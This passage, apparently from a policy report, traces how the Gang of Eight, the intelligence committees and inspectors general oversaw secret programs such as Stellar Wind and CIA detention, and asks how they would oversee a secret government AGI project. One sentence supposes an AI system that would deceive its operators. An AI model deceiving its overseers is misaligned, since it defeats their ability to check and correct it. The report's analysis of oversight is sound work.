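Justice Department lawyers discovered the program's legal weakness. John Yoo, a lawyer there, had alone written the early opinions that supported it. After he left in 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his work and concluded that he had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not justify those activities. Bush's authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify certain activities unless the White House changed them.

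On the afternoon of March 10, Cheney and other officials called an emergency meeting in the White House Situation Room to tell the Gang of Eight about the impasse. It was the first documented briefing of all eight leaders together, more than two years after the program began. The White House did not invite anyone from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about the legal objection from the officials who were resisting it.

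Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, testified in 2007 that "the consensus in the room" had been to continue the activities, at least for the moment. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who had led the Senate Democrats, issued statements denying any consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. Gonzales's handwritten notes fit his testimony. The inspectors general considered what was said at the meeting beyond the scope of their review, so they did not try to interview the members.

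That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Gonzales later said he may have told Ashcroft that officials had met with congressional leaders to pursue a change in the law. Ashcroft refused to sign. Bush renewed the program the next day on Gonzales's certification alone. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, complained to Card that keeping the Justice Department out of the congressional briefing had contributed to the impression of an "end run" around Comey.

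Comey and Mueller, both ready to resign, took their objections to Bush on March 12. Five days later he decided to modify some of the activities and stop others. The eight leaders had known about the dispute for a week by then, but Bush acted because of pressure from inside the executive branch.

### After the press report

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping on December 16, 2005. Bush confirmed it the next day and said officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. He later said those leaders had been free to approve or disapprove. Two of them disputed this, while others said they could not recall certain colleagues objecting. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had ever suggested that the NSA stop. This is consistent with Rockefeller's letter, in which he protested that he could not judge the program.

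Within weeks Cumming had examined whether the small briefings were legal. From public descriptions, he wrote, the program looked like intelligence collection and not covert action, so telling only the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". The likely defense, he wrote, would rest on the law's "due regard" clause and on the committee leaders' past acceptance of limited briefings. But he noted that Congress had recognized a right to withhold a program's sensitive details, which is different from hiding the whole program from the committees. Three years later, Secrecy News reported, the incoming director of national intelligence and the incoming CIA director both told the Senate that the program had not been a covert action, although neither had yet seen the classified files.

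The White House briefed more members of Congress only gradually. In February 2006 officials gave House committee members a partial account, which Harman told the Los Angeles Times (2006) was "the first chance our membership has had to have a clue". The full committees did not get their first NSA briefing on the program until May 17, the day before the Senate opened hearings on Hayden's nomination to run the CIA. The pending confirmation vote gave senators leverage that Rockefeller had lacked in 2003. Roberts now said that his committee could not meet its constitutional responsibilities without knowing about the program. Senator Evan Bayh was still unsure after his first briefing. "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know," he told USA Today.

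That same day the administration declassified a list of its briefings to members. It had held 30 since the program began, half of them in the five months after the Times report, and 31 members had attended at least one. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* counted 95 attendances in total, or about three per attending member. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*, no session before May 17 had included more than a dozen members.

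The inspectors general counted 49 briefings through January 2007, including briefings for staff. Seventeen came before the Times report, roughly one every three months while the program was secret. The NSA gave the other 32 in the about 13 months after the report.

### Who gets told now

Presidents do not have to use the Gang of Eight procedure for open military operations. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 calls for them to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and requires a report within 48 hours, but it does not mention the eight. The president largely decides whether the leaders hear in advance. Before American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House told the Republican leaders of both chambers. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees learned afterwards. In January 2026, when American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro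 of Venezuela, the administration did not notify congressional leaders in advance, and President Trump said that Congress tends to leak.

In November 2026, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a classified briefing to staff of both intelligence committees instead of to leaders, according to *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026), which drew on newspaper accounts. The briefing was about Alice Huang, a former executive of a Singapore company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips. The New York Times had reported on October 29 that she had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and had passed intelligence to China. The Justice Department says it has not concluded that she was a spy.

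The briefers reportedly left out the most sensitive intelligence about her, as well as a classified memo drafted under Secretary of State Marco Rubio's supervision. The staffers asked for a copy of the memo, which they could do only because they knew it existed.

### The defense of small briefings

Defenders of limited notice usually have something like the hostage rescue in mind. When lives depend on surprise, a president can reach eight people quickly, and they are less likely to leak than the full committees. The group includes four leaders from each party, so a president who tells all of them cannot hide an operation from the opposition. Defenders add that members have more influence than they admit. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who chaired the House committee, called it "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing. He said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed.

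The need to act quickly is a good reason to brief only eight leaders on a rescue mission that ends within days, but a poor one for Stellar Wind, which ran for more than five years. Bush signed a new authorization about every six weeks, 43 in all, and could have briefed the full committees before any of them. A project to build AGI would also take years.

The eight leaders have a good record on leaks. Nobody has shown that the members briefed on Stellar Wind leaked it, and Rockefeller kept his letter private until the program was public. The known leak came from the executive branch, where the number of people with access had grown fastest. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later acknowledged that he had tipped off the Times. This doesn't prove that the full committees would have been as discreet as the eight.

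Including both parties in the briefings helped less than it should have. After the press report, Democrats who had attended said they had objected or could not judge, while Republicans who had attended said they did not remember any objections. Briefing both parties can assure the public that the opposition agreed only if someone can show what the opposition said.

Hoekstra's example shows that a private complaint can work when the president is willing to listen. Congress's usual fallback, cutting off funding, was hardly available for Stellar Wind. The NSA spent about $146 million in supplemental counterterrorism funds on the program over five years. To block that spending, Rockefeller or Pelosi would have needed the votes of colleagues who did not know the program existed.

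## Oversight by the full intelligence committees

Rockefeller complained in 2003 that he could not consult anyone about what he had heard. The full intelligence committees are better placed because they have about 40 members between them, permanent staffs with clearances, the power to subpoena witnesses and a say over every intelligence budget. If any cleared overseers can substitute for public disclosure, these committees should be able to.

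### From the Church and Pike inquiries to permanent committees

For almost 30 years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, a few senior senators oversaw it by informal agreement. Senate leaders gave the job to special subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees (Raiford 1976, *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). In 1955 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee that the CIA would have had to keep "fully and currently informed", but the Senate rejected it 59 to 27.

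In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States, in violation of its charter. Each chamber then set up a temporary committee to investigate the agencies. Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the Senate's, and Representative Otis Pike of New York came to lead the House's. The Church Committee confirmed that the agencies had wiretapped Americans, opened their mail and tried to disrupt dissident groups. It also found that they had interfered in other countries' politics to a degree the old subcommittees apparently hadn't known about. Those subcommittees could have asked about all of these activities, but Congress didn't investigate until the article appeared.

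Both inquiries ended in a fight over publication. President Ford asked the Church Committee to suppress its report on plots to assassinate foreign leaders, but the committee published it anyway. In January 1976 the House voted to keep the Pike Committee's final report secret until the president cleared it, but it soon leaked to the press. The Pike Committee recommended that any permanent successor have a recognized right to release information. According to Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (2018), the House later adopted Pike's wording unchanged in its rules.

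The Senate nearly created a much weaker committee. The Rules Committee approved, by a single vote, a version of the bill that removed the new panel's authority over budgets and its right to release secrets over the president's objection. A compromise restored both, and the Senate passed it as Senate Resolution 400 in May 1976, by 72 votes to 22. The House set up its own committee in July 1977.

### What the committees can demand

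In 1976 the Senate appointed eight Democrats and seven Republicans to its intelligence committee. The majority party still gets only one more seat than the minority, however large its lead in the full Senate. The resolution that created the committee reserves eight seats for members of four other committees, so some members who learn the agencies' secrets also oversee the armed forces, the courts or foreign policy.

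Under the Senate committee's rules, five members can request an investigation from either the chair or the vice chair, who belongs to the minority party. The House committee's chair has much more control. Under the Congressional Record's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 119th Congress* (2025), an investigation can begin only if the chair approves it after consulting the senior minority member, and the chair can end it at any time. A House chair from the president's party could therefore stop an inquiry into a secret AGI program without a vote.

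Both committees do most of their work in private. The House committee closes all its briefings to the public and can vote to close a hearing if the discussion might endanger national security. In the Senate, a witness at a closed classified hearing may bring a lawyer only if the lawyer has a clearance.

The committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but subpoenas are hard to enforce against executive officials, so in practice they mostly help the committees bargain. The Senate committee must vote to seek a contempt citation, and then the full Senate must act. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's orders.

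The committees have more leverage through the budget. Each year they write the bill that authorizes the intelligence agencies' spending, with the amounts in a classified annex. The government publishes only a total for the National Intelligence Program, which was about $76 billion in 2024. A $10 billion AGI program inside that budget would raise the total by about 13 percent unless officials cut something else. An outsider might notice the increase but couldn't tell what caused it.

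Agencies can sometimes do without the committees' authorization. Congress passed no intelligence authorization act between December 2004 and October 2010, but the agencies kept operating. The appropriations committees met the legal condition for spending by including a sentence in their own bills that treated the money as specifically authorized.

Other members of Congress depend on what the committees let them see. When a representative from outside the House committee asks for its classified files, the chair consults the senior minority member and may grant access to all of them, some of them, a briefing instead, or nothing. The executive branch can ask the committee to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee opens its classified files to any representative who asks and has a need to know, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by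 Congress* (2026). Under these rules, more representatives could read about an AGI program at the Pentagon than about the same program at the National Security Agency, though the access lists for its compartments would still apply.

Members who do gain access will have little staff help. House rules allow each representative two aides with clearances, but neither may see the compartmented intelligence that the most sensitive programs produce. Senators also get two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees.

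The executive branch has used the intelligence committees' special status as a reason to withhold information from everyone else. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said repeatedly that the answers to members' questions were classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he treated secret intelligence as a matter for the intelligence committees alone. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman, asked how his committee could do its oversight under those conditions. The NSA had not yet briefed the full intelligence committees on its warrantless wiretapping either.

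### Releasing a secret over the president's objection

The committees' strongest power is to make classified information public. Under section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the Senate committee can vote to publish information it holds if it decides that doing so would serve the public interest. If the executive branch provided the information and wants it kept secret, the committee must consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notify the president.

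The president has five days to object, and must do so personally and in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The committee may publish if the president does not object. Otherwise, the full Senate meets in closed session and can approve the release, forbid it, or let the committee decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes a similar procedure in the House, without the consultation with party leaders.

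The Senate has apparently never used section 8. A McClatchy reporter, in an article carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2013), found no use in almost 40 years, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) lists no Senate case either. The legal blog Point of Order (2014) suggested that the elaborate procedure was part of the reason.

The House committee has voted once to use its version of this power, and the Senate committee never has. In January 2018 the House committee's Republicans, led by Devin Nunes, voted to release a classified memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance during the 2016 election campaign. They voted against releasing the Democrats' reply, then changed their minds some days later. President Trump agreed to declassify the Republican memo, so the full House never had to vote, and neither committee has used the power to publish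 something against a president's wishes.

Trump's lawyer, Don McGahn, nevertheless disputed that Congress had the power. He told the committee that releasing the memo on its own authority would raise serious constitutional concerns and that the White House would treat the vote as a request for the president to declassify it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published the opposite view, that either chamber can release classified information over a president's objection and only the chamber's own rules can delay the release. No court has settled the question, because neither chamber has yet voted to override a president's objection.

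Senators have considered using section 8 several times and given up. In the early 1990s, a committee seeking information about missing prisoners from the Vietnam War decided against it because the committee would have had to identify the documents in advance and already have them. It asked President George H. W. Bush to order the release instead, and he did. The need to already have the documents would matter a great deal for a secret AGI program, since the committee could publish only what officials had given it.

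In 2003 Bob Graham asked his own committee to publish the parts of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks that the Bush administration wanted to keep secret, including a section on the support the hijackers had received in the United States. The chairman, Pat Roberts, and the vice chairman, Rockefeller, refused without holding a vote. They wrote that intelligence officials' testimony had persuaded them that publication could harm counterterrorism work. The government released the section on the hijackers' support in 2016, with some parts blacked out.

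A threat to use the rule may help even if the vote never happens. Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a report on who was responsible for killing the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Saudi Arabia's Istanbul consulate. The Trump administration missed the deadline, and in January 2020 Senator Ron Wyden said he would invoke section 8. Satter wrote in *US senator presses for declassified report on Jamal Khashoggi’s slaying* that no such move had ever made it out of the committee. The report was eventually released without a section 8 vote. Avril Haines promised Wyden at her confirmation hearing in January 2021 that she would release an unclassified report if she became director, and she did so the next month.

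An individual member who thinks something is wrongly classified has even less recourse. Senator Chris Murphy tried to challenge the secrecy of the administration's report on its killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The government panel that hears classification appeals replied that it would not consider an appeal from any member of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator’s Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*.

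### The CIA detention program

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and hold terrorism suspects, and the agency built a network of secret prisons. In August 2002 its interrogators began waterboarding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The CIA first briefed the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee on its harsh methods the next month. It did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. By then, 117 of the 119 people the committee later identified as detainees had entered CIA custody.

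The early briefings were so poorly documented that members and the CIA later argued about what had happened in them. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi said that the CIA had misled her in 2002 by telling her it was not waterboarding anyone. Porter Goss, who attended the same briefing, said the agency had explained that it would use the interrogation methods. The CIA also listed four dates on which it had briefed Graham. He checked his daily notebooks, found that three of the briefings had never taken place, and said the agency had conceded this.

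Another press report led to the committee's investigation. In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Michael Hayden, by then the agency's director, offered the committee the written cables that described the same sessions. Staff who read them concluded that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told the committee, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole program.

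The Republicans withdrew from the study that year, arguing that CIA officers would no longer agree to interviews because Attorney General Eric Holder had widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. The Democratic staff continued with documents alone. They read cables, emails and other records from a collection of more than six million pages, in a building the CIA supplied in northern Virginia. In December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages, which had cost $40 million.

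The staff counted at least 119 detainees, of whom at least 26 did not meet the CIA's standard for detention. Hayden had told Congress there were fewer than 100. According to an email in the agency's files, when an officer told him in January 2009 that there had been more, he instructed the officer to keep the number at 98. Hayden has denied trying to mislead Congress. An appendix compares his April 2007 testimony to the committee, point by point, with CIA records that contradict it. The staff also examined the 20 counterterrorism successes that the agency had most often credited to harsh interrogation, and concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects.

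In its June 2013 reply, the CIA admitted it had been unprepared to run prisons, had made serious mistakes and had given some inaccurate information about the program. But it denied systematically and intentionally misleading Congress or anyone else, and it maintained that detainees had provided intelligence that saved lives. John Brennan, the director at the time of publication, said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had produced that intelligence.

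Six Republican members, led by Saxby Chambliss, published a long dissent. They argued that the program had produced valuable intelligence and that the Democrats had misread the records because they had interviewed no one involved. The lack of interviews weakens conclusions about what officials intended, but it matters less for the number of prisoners or the dates of briefings, which the CIA's own records established.

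The investigators had to work on computers the CIA controlled. In January 2014, agency employees searched the part of the network reserved for the committee's staff, whom they suspected of having obtained an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to share. In March, Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairwoman, said on the Senate floor that the CIA might have violated the Constitution. Brennan denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July, the CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. An agency lawyer had meanwhile asked the Justice Department to investigate the committee's staff, but the department declined to open a criminal case against either side. At her hearing in 2021, Haines acknowledged that the spying had been wrong, according to *DNI Nominee Haines Pledges to Release Unclassified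 Report*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

The committee never invoked section 8 to publish its findings. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to ask the administration to declassify the summary, then spent months negotiating over what to black out. It published about 500 pages that December, together with the Republicans' dissent. The full study is still secret. The public can't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it is a congressional record, which the act does not cover.

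Briefing the full committees had made some difference earlier. Once all their members knew about the CIA's interrogation methods, the committees began to push back. In early 2008 Congress passed an intelligence bill, with the committees' support, that would have limited the CIA to the methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it. By the time the committees pushed back, the public knew about the program too, so it is hard to tell whether the briefings or public knowledge mattered more.

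The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program is the best evidence that cleared overseers can find out what a secret program did. Committee staff used CIA cables to find errors in what the agency had told Congress, which newspapers could not have done without the cables. But the staff started after the program had stopped taking prisoners and took almost four years to finish. The CIA's own inspector general had criticized the program years earlier, in a 2004 review.

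### Telephone records

The committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records while it was happening. In May 2006 the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly all records of Americans' calls were relevant, because analysts might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

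Section 215 was due to expire, so Congress had to vote on whether to renew it. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the two committees a five-page classified paper on the program and asked them to make it available to every member of Congress. The paper plainly stated that the court's orders covered substantially all calls the companies handled, including calls entirely within the United States. In early 2010 both committees invited their colleagues to read it in a secure room.

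The department sent an updated paper in February 2011, before the next renewal. The Senate committee invited all senators to read it. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House committee, did not pass the invitation on to other representatives and arranged closed briefings instead. The House voted 250 to 153 that May to renew section 215. Members first elected in November 2010 had not had a chance to read either paper.

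Neither committee has published a count of the members who read the papers in 2010 or 2011. A surveillance court judge who upheld the program in August 2013 wrote that she didn't need to ask how many had. She reasoned that because Congress had renewed the law after the executive branch offered to explain it, Congress had approved the government's interpretation. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, because many members and the whole public had not known what Congress was supposed to have approved.

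Wyden sat on the Senate committee and opposed the program. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, so few people outside the committee could judge whether he was right.

Senator Ron Wyden tried again at an open hearing on March 12, 2013, when he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper's office the question a day earlier and gave him a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but he did not. Committee members who had heard about the program knew that the answer was false, but none of them corrected it in public.

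Under Section 8, Wyden could have asked the committee to publish the truth, though he would have needed the votes of colleagues who supported the program. He told McClatchy in 2013 that he hadn't known the provision existed, and neither had Tom Coburn, a Republican on the same committee.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order for telephone records, which newspapers published in June 2013. Clapper apologized to the committee for an answer he called "clearly erroneous". Sensenbrenner, the Patriot Act's chief sponsor in the House, said the order went beyond what the law allowed. Congress had renewed the law in 2011, when the program was secret, but voted to end the bulk collection two years after the public learned of it.

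The CIA had hidden its prisons from most of the Senate committee, and what it told the committee was often wrong. The committees' members had a much better chance to judge the telephone program, because the 2009 paper was accurate about the main fact. But most of them accepted the program, and Wyden could not take his objection to voters, a problem that more complete briefings would not have solved.

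### The committees and AI in 2026

The committees have begun to treat AI as a regular part of their work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which chairman Tom Cotton sent to the full Senate in May, has 11 sections on AI. Their headings cover a review of how the agencies use AI to support targeting, reports on "novel uses" of AI, research on whether it could cause unintended escalation, and a ban on certain models on intelligence systems. Another section would repeal some of the reports and briefings that agencies now owe Congress.

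None of the 11 headings mentions building an advanced model. An outsider can infer little from this about whether the committee is closely overseeing a secret AGI project, because the committee would put any instructions about one in the classified papers that accompany the bill.

The House committee's recent public work has focused on foreign threats. Its report at the end of August 2026 warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster comparable to September 11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The committee described how adversaries use AI for cyberattacks and propaganda. One of its witnesses, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, urged the United States to keep its lead in AI and deny the technology to China. None of the committee's six subcommittees is dedicated to AI. The subcommittee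 that covers the NSA and cyber operations would presumably oversee an AGI program at that agency.

On September 14 Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of the most advanced AI models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported the demand two days after Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. Schumer is one of the Gang of Eight and can receive secrets that most senators can't. His request for a briefing for all 100 was closer to what the Justice Department offered in 2010. After such a briefing, senators could vote on AI legislation knowing what the tests had shown, but could not explain the classified part of their reasons to voters.

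Critics doubt that Congress is using the powers it already has. In the summer 2026 Bulwark essay *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an author who helped write the 2004 law that reorganized the intelligence agencies complained that Congress had let a major foreign surveillance law expire in June. The author also complained that Congress had stood by while the president installed an acting director of national intelligence without a hearing or a Senate vote. Jay Clayton has since taken the post, but the complaint about Congress doesn't depend on who holds it.

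Cotton and Rick Crawford, both Arkansas Republicans, have chaired the two committees since 2025, with the Democrats Mark Warner and Jim Himes as the senior minority members. After the Congress elected on November 3, 2026 takes office in January 2027, its party leaders will decide who runs each committee. The majority leader picks the Senate chair, and the speaker picks the House chair and can also remove them. Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner with Crawford in January 2025. Turner said Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", President-elect Trump's home in Florida. Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision.

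## Inspectors general and classified complaints

The CIA's inspector general (IG) read the cables about the agency's prisons before Senate staff did, and criticized the interrogations in 2004, while the program was still running. An IG reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. IG staff hold clearances, work close to the programs they check, and can start an inquiry without a committee vote.

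Congress created most of these offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978. It gave the CIA a Senate-confirmed IG in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, and in 2010 it created one for the whole intelligence community, inside the office of the director of national intelligence. Christopher Fox has held that post since October 2025. His office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) counts 12 IGs who each oversee at least one of the intelligence community's 18 agencies and offices.

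### What an inspector general can and cannot do

Section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community, "direct access" to all records of the programs he oversees, and access to any employee or contractor. Officials can't refuse him a document merely because of its classification or compartment. He can put witnesses under oath, and employees who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs. He must report possible federal crimes to the attorney general. If he has tried every alternative and still can't get significant documents, he must tell the intelligence committees immediately.

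An inspector general (IG) can recommend changes to a program, but the agency decides whether to make them. At the end of March 2026, agencies had not yet resolved 84 recommendations from Inspector General Fox's office. If an IG concluded that a secret AGI program had skipped its safety tests, the IG could send Congress a report, but training would continue unless the agency head or the president stopped it.

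Fox also can't compel testimony from people who have left the government. He can subpoena documents and other evidence, but not from federal agencies. In March 2021 his office began investigating a former senior official who had contacted old colleagues to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Fox (2026) told the House Intelligence Committee in his *Statement for the Record* that his office first interviewed the official in December 2024. He complained that agencies routinely use "delay, deter, deny" tactics against his investigators.

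Fox has a reason to stress his office's weakness, since he wants Congress to give him criminal investigators, but he describes a specific obstacle. His office has no technical connection to most records outside the director's own office, so it must ask the agencies for them. The people who fetch the records may work for the person under investigation. An AGI program would keep its most important evidence, such as training logs and test results, on its own computers. Fox asked for the power to inspect every system "without exceptions for novel technologies".

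The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena witnesses but has not always obtained the evidence it sought. In December 2025 the office reported on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes on Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Many of the messages were no longer on his phone, so the investigators relied partly on the copy The Atlantic had published.

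An IG must also know that a program exists. The NSA's IG did not gain access to the agency's warrantless surveillance program until August 2002, ten months after it began, by which time hundreds of people had access. In 2006 President George W. Bush refused clearances to the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, an internal ethics office that wanted to investigate the lawyers who had approved the surveillance. The office closed its inquiry and could reopen it only in late 2007, after Bush relented.

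Inspectors general may also lack the expertise to evaluate an AGI program. Wilhelm (2026), in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, describes IG work as extending to technical programs and more complex methods of analysis. Fox's office has already examined how the director's office uses AI, and says that work led to several provisions in the 2026 intelligence authorization act. But checking how an agency adopts AI tools is much easier than judging whether a new system would deceive its operators. Fox's office can hire outside experts under contract, but they would need clearances and a place on the program's access list.

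### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

The 1978 act generally forbids agency heads from blocking an IG's audit or investigation. Congress made exceptions for several national security officials, including the three most likely to control a secret AGI program at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

| Official | When the official may block an inquiry | What Congress must hear |
|---|---|---|
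| Secretary of defense | To preserve national security interests, if the inquiry needs access to sensitive matters such as operational plans or intelligence | The IG notifies the armed services and government oversight committees within 30 days, and the secretary sends them reasons within 30 days after that |
| CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends the intelligence committees a classified statement of reasons within seven days |
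| Director of national intelligence | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends the intelligence committees a suitably classified statement of reasons within seven days |

Each official decides alone whether the test is met. At the director of national intelligence's office, the IG can send the committees comments on the director's statement of reasons, but may receive only part of it if the rest would reveal sources or methods. The committees would at least learn that an inquiry had existed and that an official had stopped it. At the Pentagon, they might wait 60 days for the secretary's reasons, long enough for a developer to make considerable progress on a training run.

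The section of the U.S. Code after *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* puts the Homeland Security IG under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in inquiries that need sensitive intelligence. The act has no comparable clause for the Energy Department. If the government built AGI at a national laboratory, the Energy Department's IG would therefore have a stronger legal position than the Pentagon's.

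Outsiders can't count how often officials have used these powers, because the notices can be classified. An agency can also obstruct an inquiry without invoking them. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, wrote to Congress that his agency's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. Public Citizen is an advocacy group critical of the administration.

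### The classified report and its public version

IGs who examine secret programs often write two reports. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* instructs the CIA's IG to reveal as little about intelligence sources and methods as a report's purpose allows, and the law for Fox's office has the same instruction. His office used to publish an unclassified report with a classified annex, but now it writes two complete versions, one for cleared readers and one for everyone.

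The version that covers October 2025 through March 2026 suggests what the public would learn about an IG's work on an AGI program. It lists 30 new recommendations but withholds the text of 12. Nine of the 30 concern the office that keeps the director's staff working in an emergency, and the public can read only two of those, both about workplace conditions. Fox withheld the other seven, which presumably include the ones about whether the office could do its job.

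An entry for an ongoing project says only that Fox's staff will inspect "a sensitive IC [intelligence community] program". Readers outside the government can't tell which agency runs the program, what it does or why the IG became interested. Members of the intelligence committees can read the classified version and ask about the program.

### Interrogation and warrantless surveillance

John Helgerson, then the CIA's IG, began a review of the agency's detention program in January 2003, after senior officers told him about a prisoner's death and improper interrogations. His classified report of May 2004 found that interrogators had used methods the Justice Department had never approved. One had held a handgun and a power drill near a hooded prisoner, and another had threatened to kill a prisoner's children. Interrogators had also waterboarded one man 183 times, using a technique that differed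 from the one described in the department's legal opinion. Helgerson concluded that the program had produced useful intelligence but that the harsh methods' contribution was hard to measure.

The CIA gave the report to the Justice Department and, in June 2004, to the leaders of the two intelligence committees. The committees' other members could not read it until September 2006. George Tenet, the CIA director, suspended the harsh methods for a time in 2004 while lawyers reviewed them. The CIA had last waterboarded a detainee in March 2003, before Helgerson finished the report. It resumed other harsh methods in the summer of 2004, and in 2005 the Justice Department wrote new opinions that allowed all of them, including waterboarding.

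The American Civil Liberties Union obtained most of the report through a lawsuit. On August 24, 2009, the day the government released it, Attorney General Eric Holder opened a preliminary criminal review of some interrogations. The Justice Department had held the full report for five years. The review ended in 2012 without charges.

The officials an IG investigates may also have ways of investigating the IG. In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered a review of Helgerson's office after officers complained that its detention inquiries were unfair. Early the next year Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his investigators.

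The five IGs who reviewed Stellar Wind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, could establish what had happened but had much less chance to influence the program. Congress ordered their review in July 2008, about a year and a half after the program had ended. The same law set new rules for such surveillance.

Their work was still valuable as history. The Justice Department's IG called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on a single lawyer for the program's first legal opinions. The IGs interviewed about 200 people, but they could not make former officials talk. Five refused, including Tenet, former attorney general John Ashcroft and David Addington, former counsel to Vice President Cheney.

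The difference between the public and classified versions mattered most for judging the program's value. In July 2009 the IGs published about 40 pages, in which they reported that most officials had difficulty citing specific successes. The classified volumes, more than 700 pages long, included figures. When the FBI sampled the tips it received from the program between 2001 and 2004, it found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution to a terrorism case. It found that none of the wiretapping tips it received from August 2004 to January 2006 had done so. The intelligence and judiciary committees could read these figures in 2009, but the public could not until 2015, when the government released them because of the New York Times lawsuit.

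### National security letters and wiretap applications

Inspectors general (IGs) have had faster results when Congress asked for a public report on a program that people already knew about. The FBI uses national security letters to demand telephone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Recipients usually could not discuss the letters, so few people could notice misuse. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's IG, Glenn Fine, to audit the FBI's use of the letters.

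Fine reported in March 2007 that the FBI had made about 143,000 requests in three years, compared with about 8,500 in 2000. His staff examined 77 investigative files in four field offices and found that 17 contained possible violations the FBI had not reported. They also found that agents had sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" requesting records immediately, often promising subpoenas that nobody was preparing. The department's classified reports to Congress had left out about 4,600 requests because the FBI's database was incomplete, an error the committees could not have found by reading the reports.

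Fine gave Congress a classified version of his report and published an unclassified one. The FBI saw his findings before publication and banned exigent letters the month the report came out. Both judiciary committees held open hearings within two weeks. The FBI then audited a tenth of its national security investigations since 2002 and found more than 1,000 possible violations. But in a follow-up report in January 2010, Fine revealed that FBI lawyers had learned of the exigent letters years earlier and had not stopped them. Because publication and Fine's pressure came at the same time, it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the FBI's response.

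The Justice Department's IG also found problems in the FBI's applications to the secret court that approves national security wiretaps. Targets almost never see these applications, so they can't point out mistakes. In March 2018 Michael Horowitz, who had succeeded Fine, began reviewing four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Republicans and Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee had just written rival memos about those applications, with access to much the same classified evidence.

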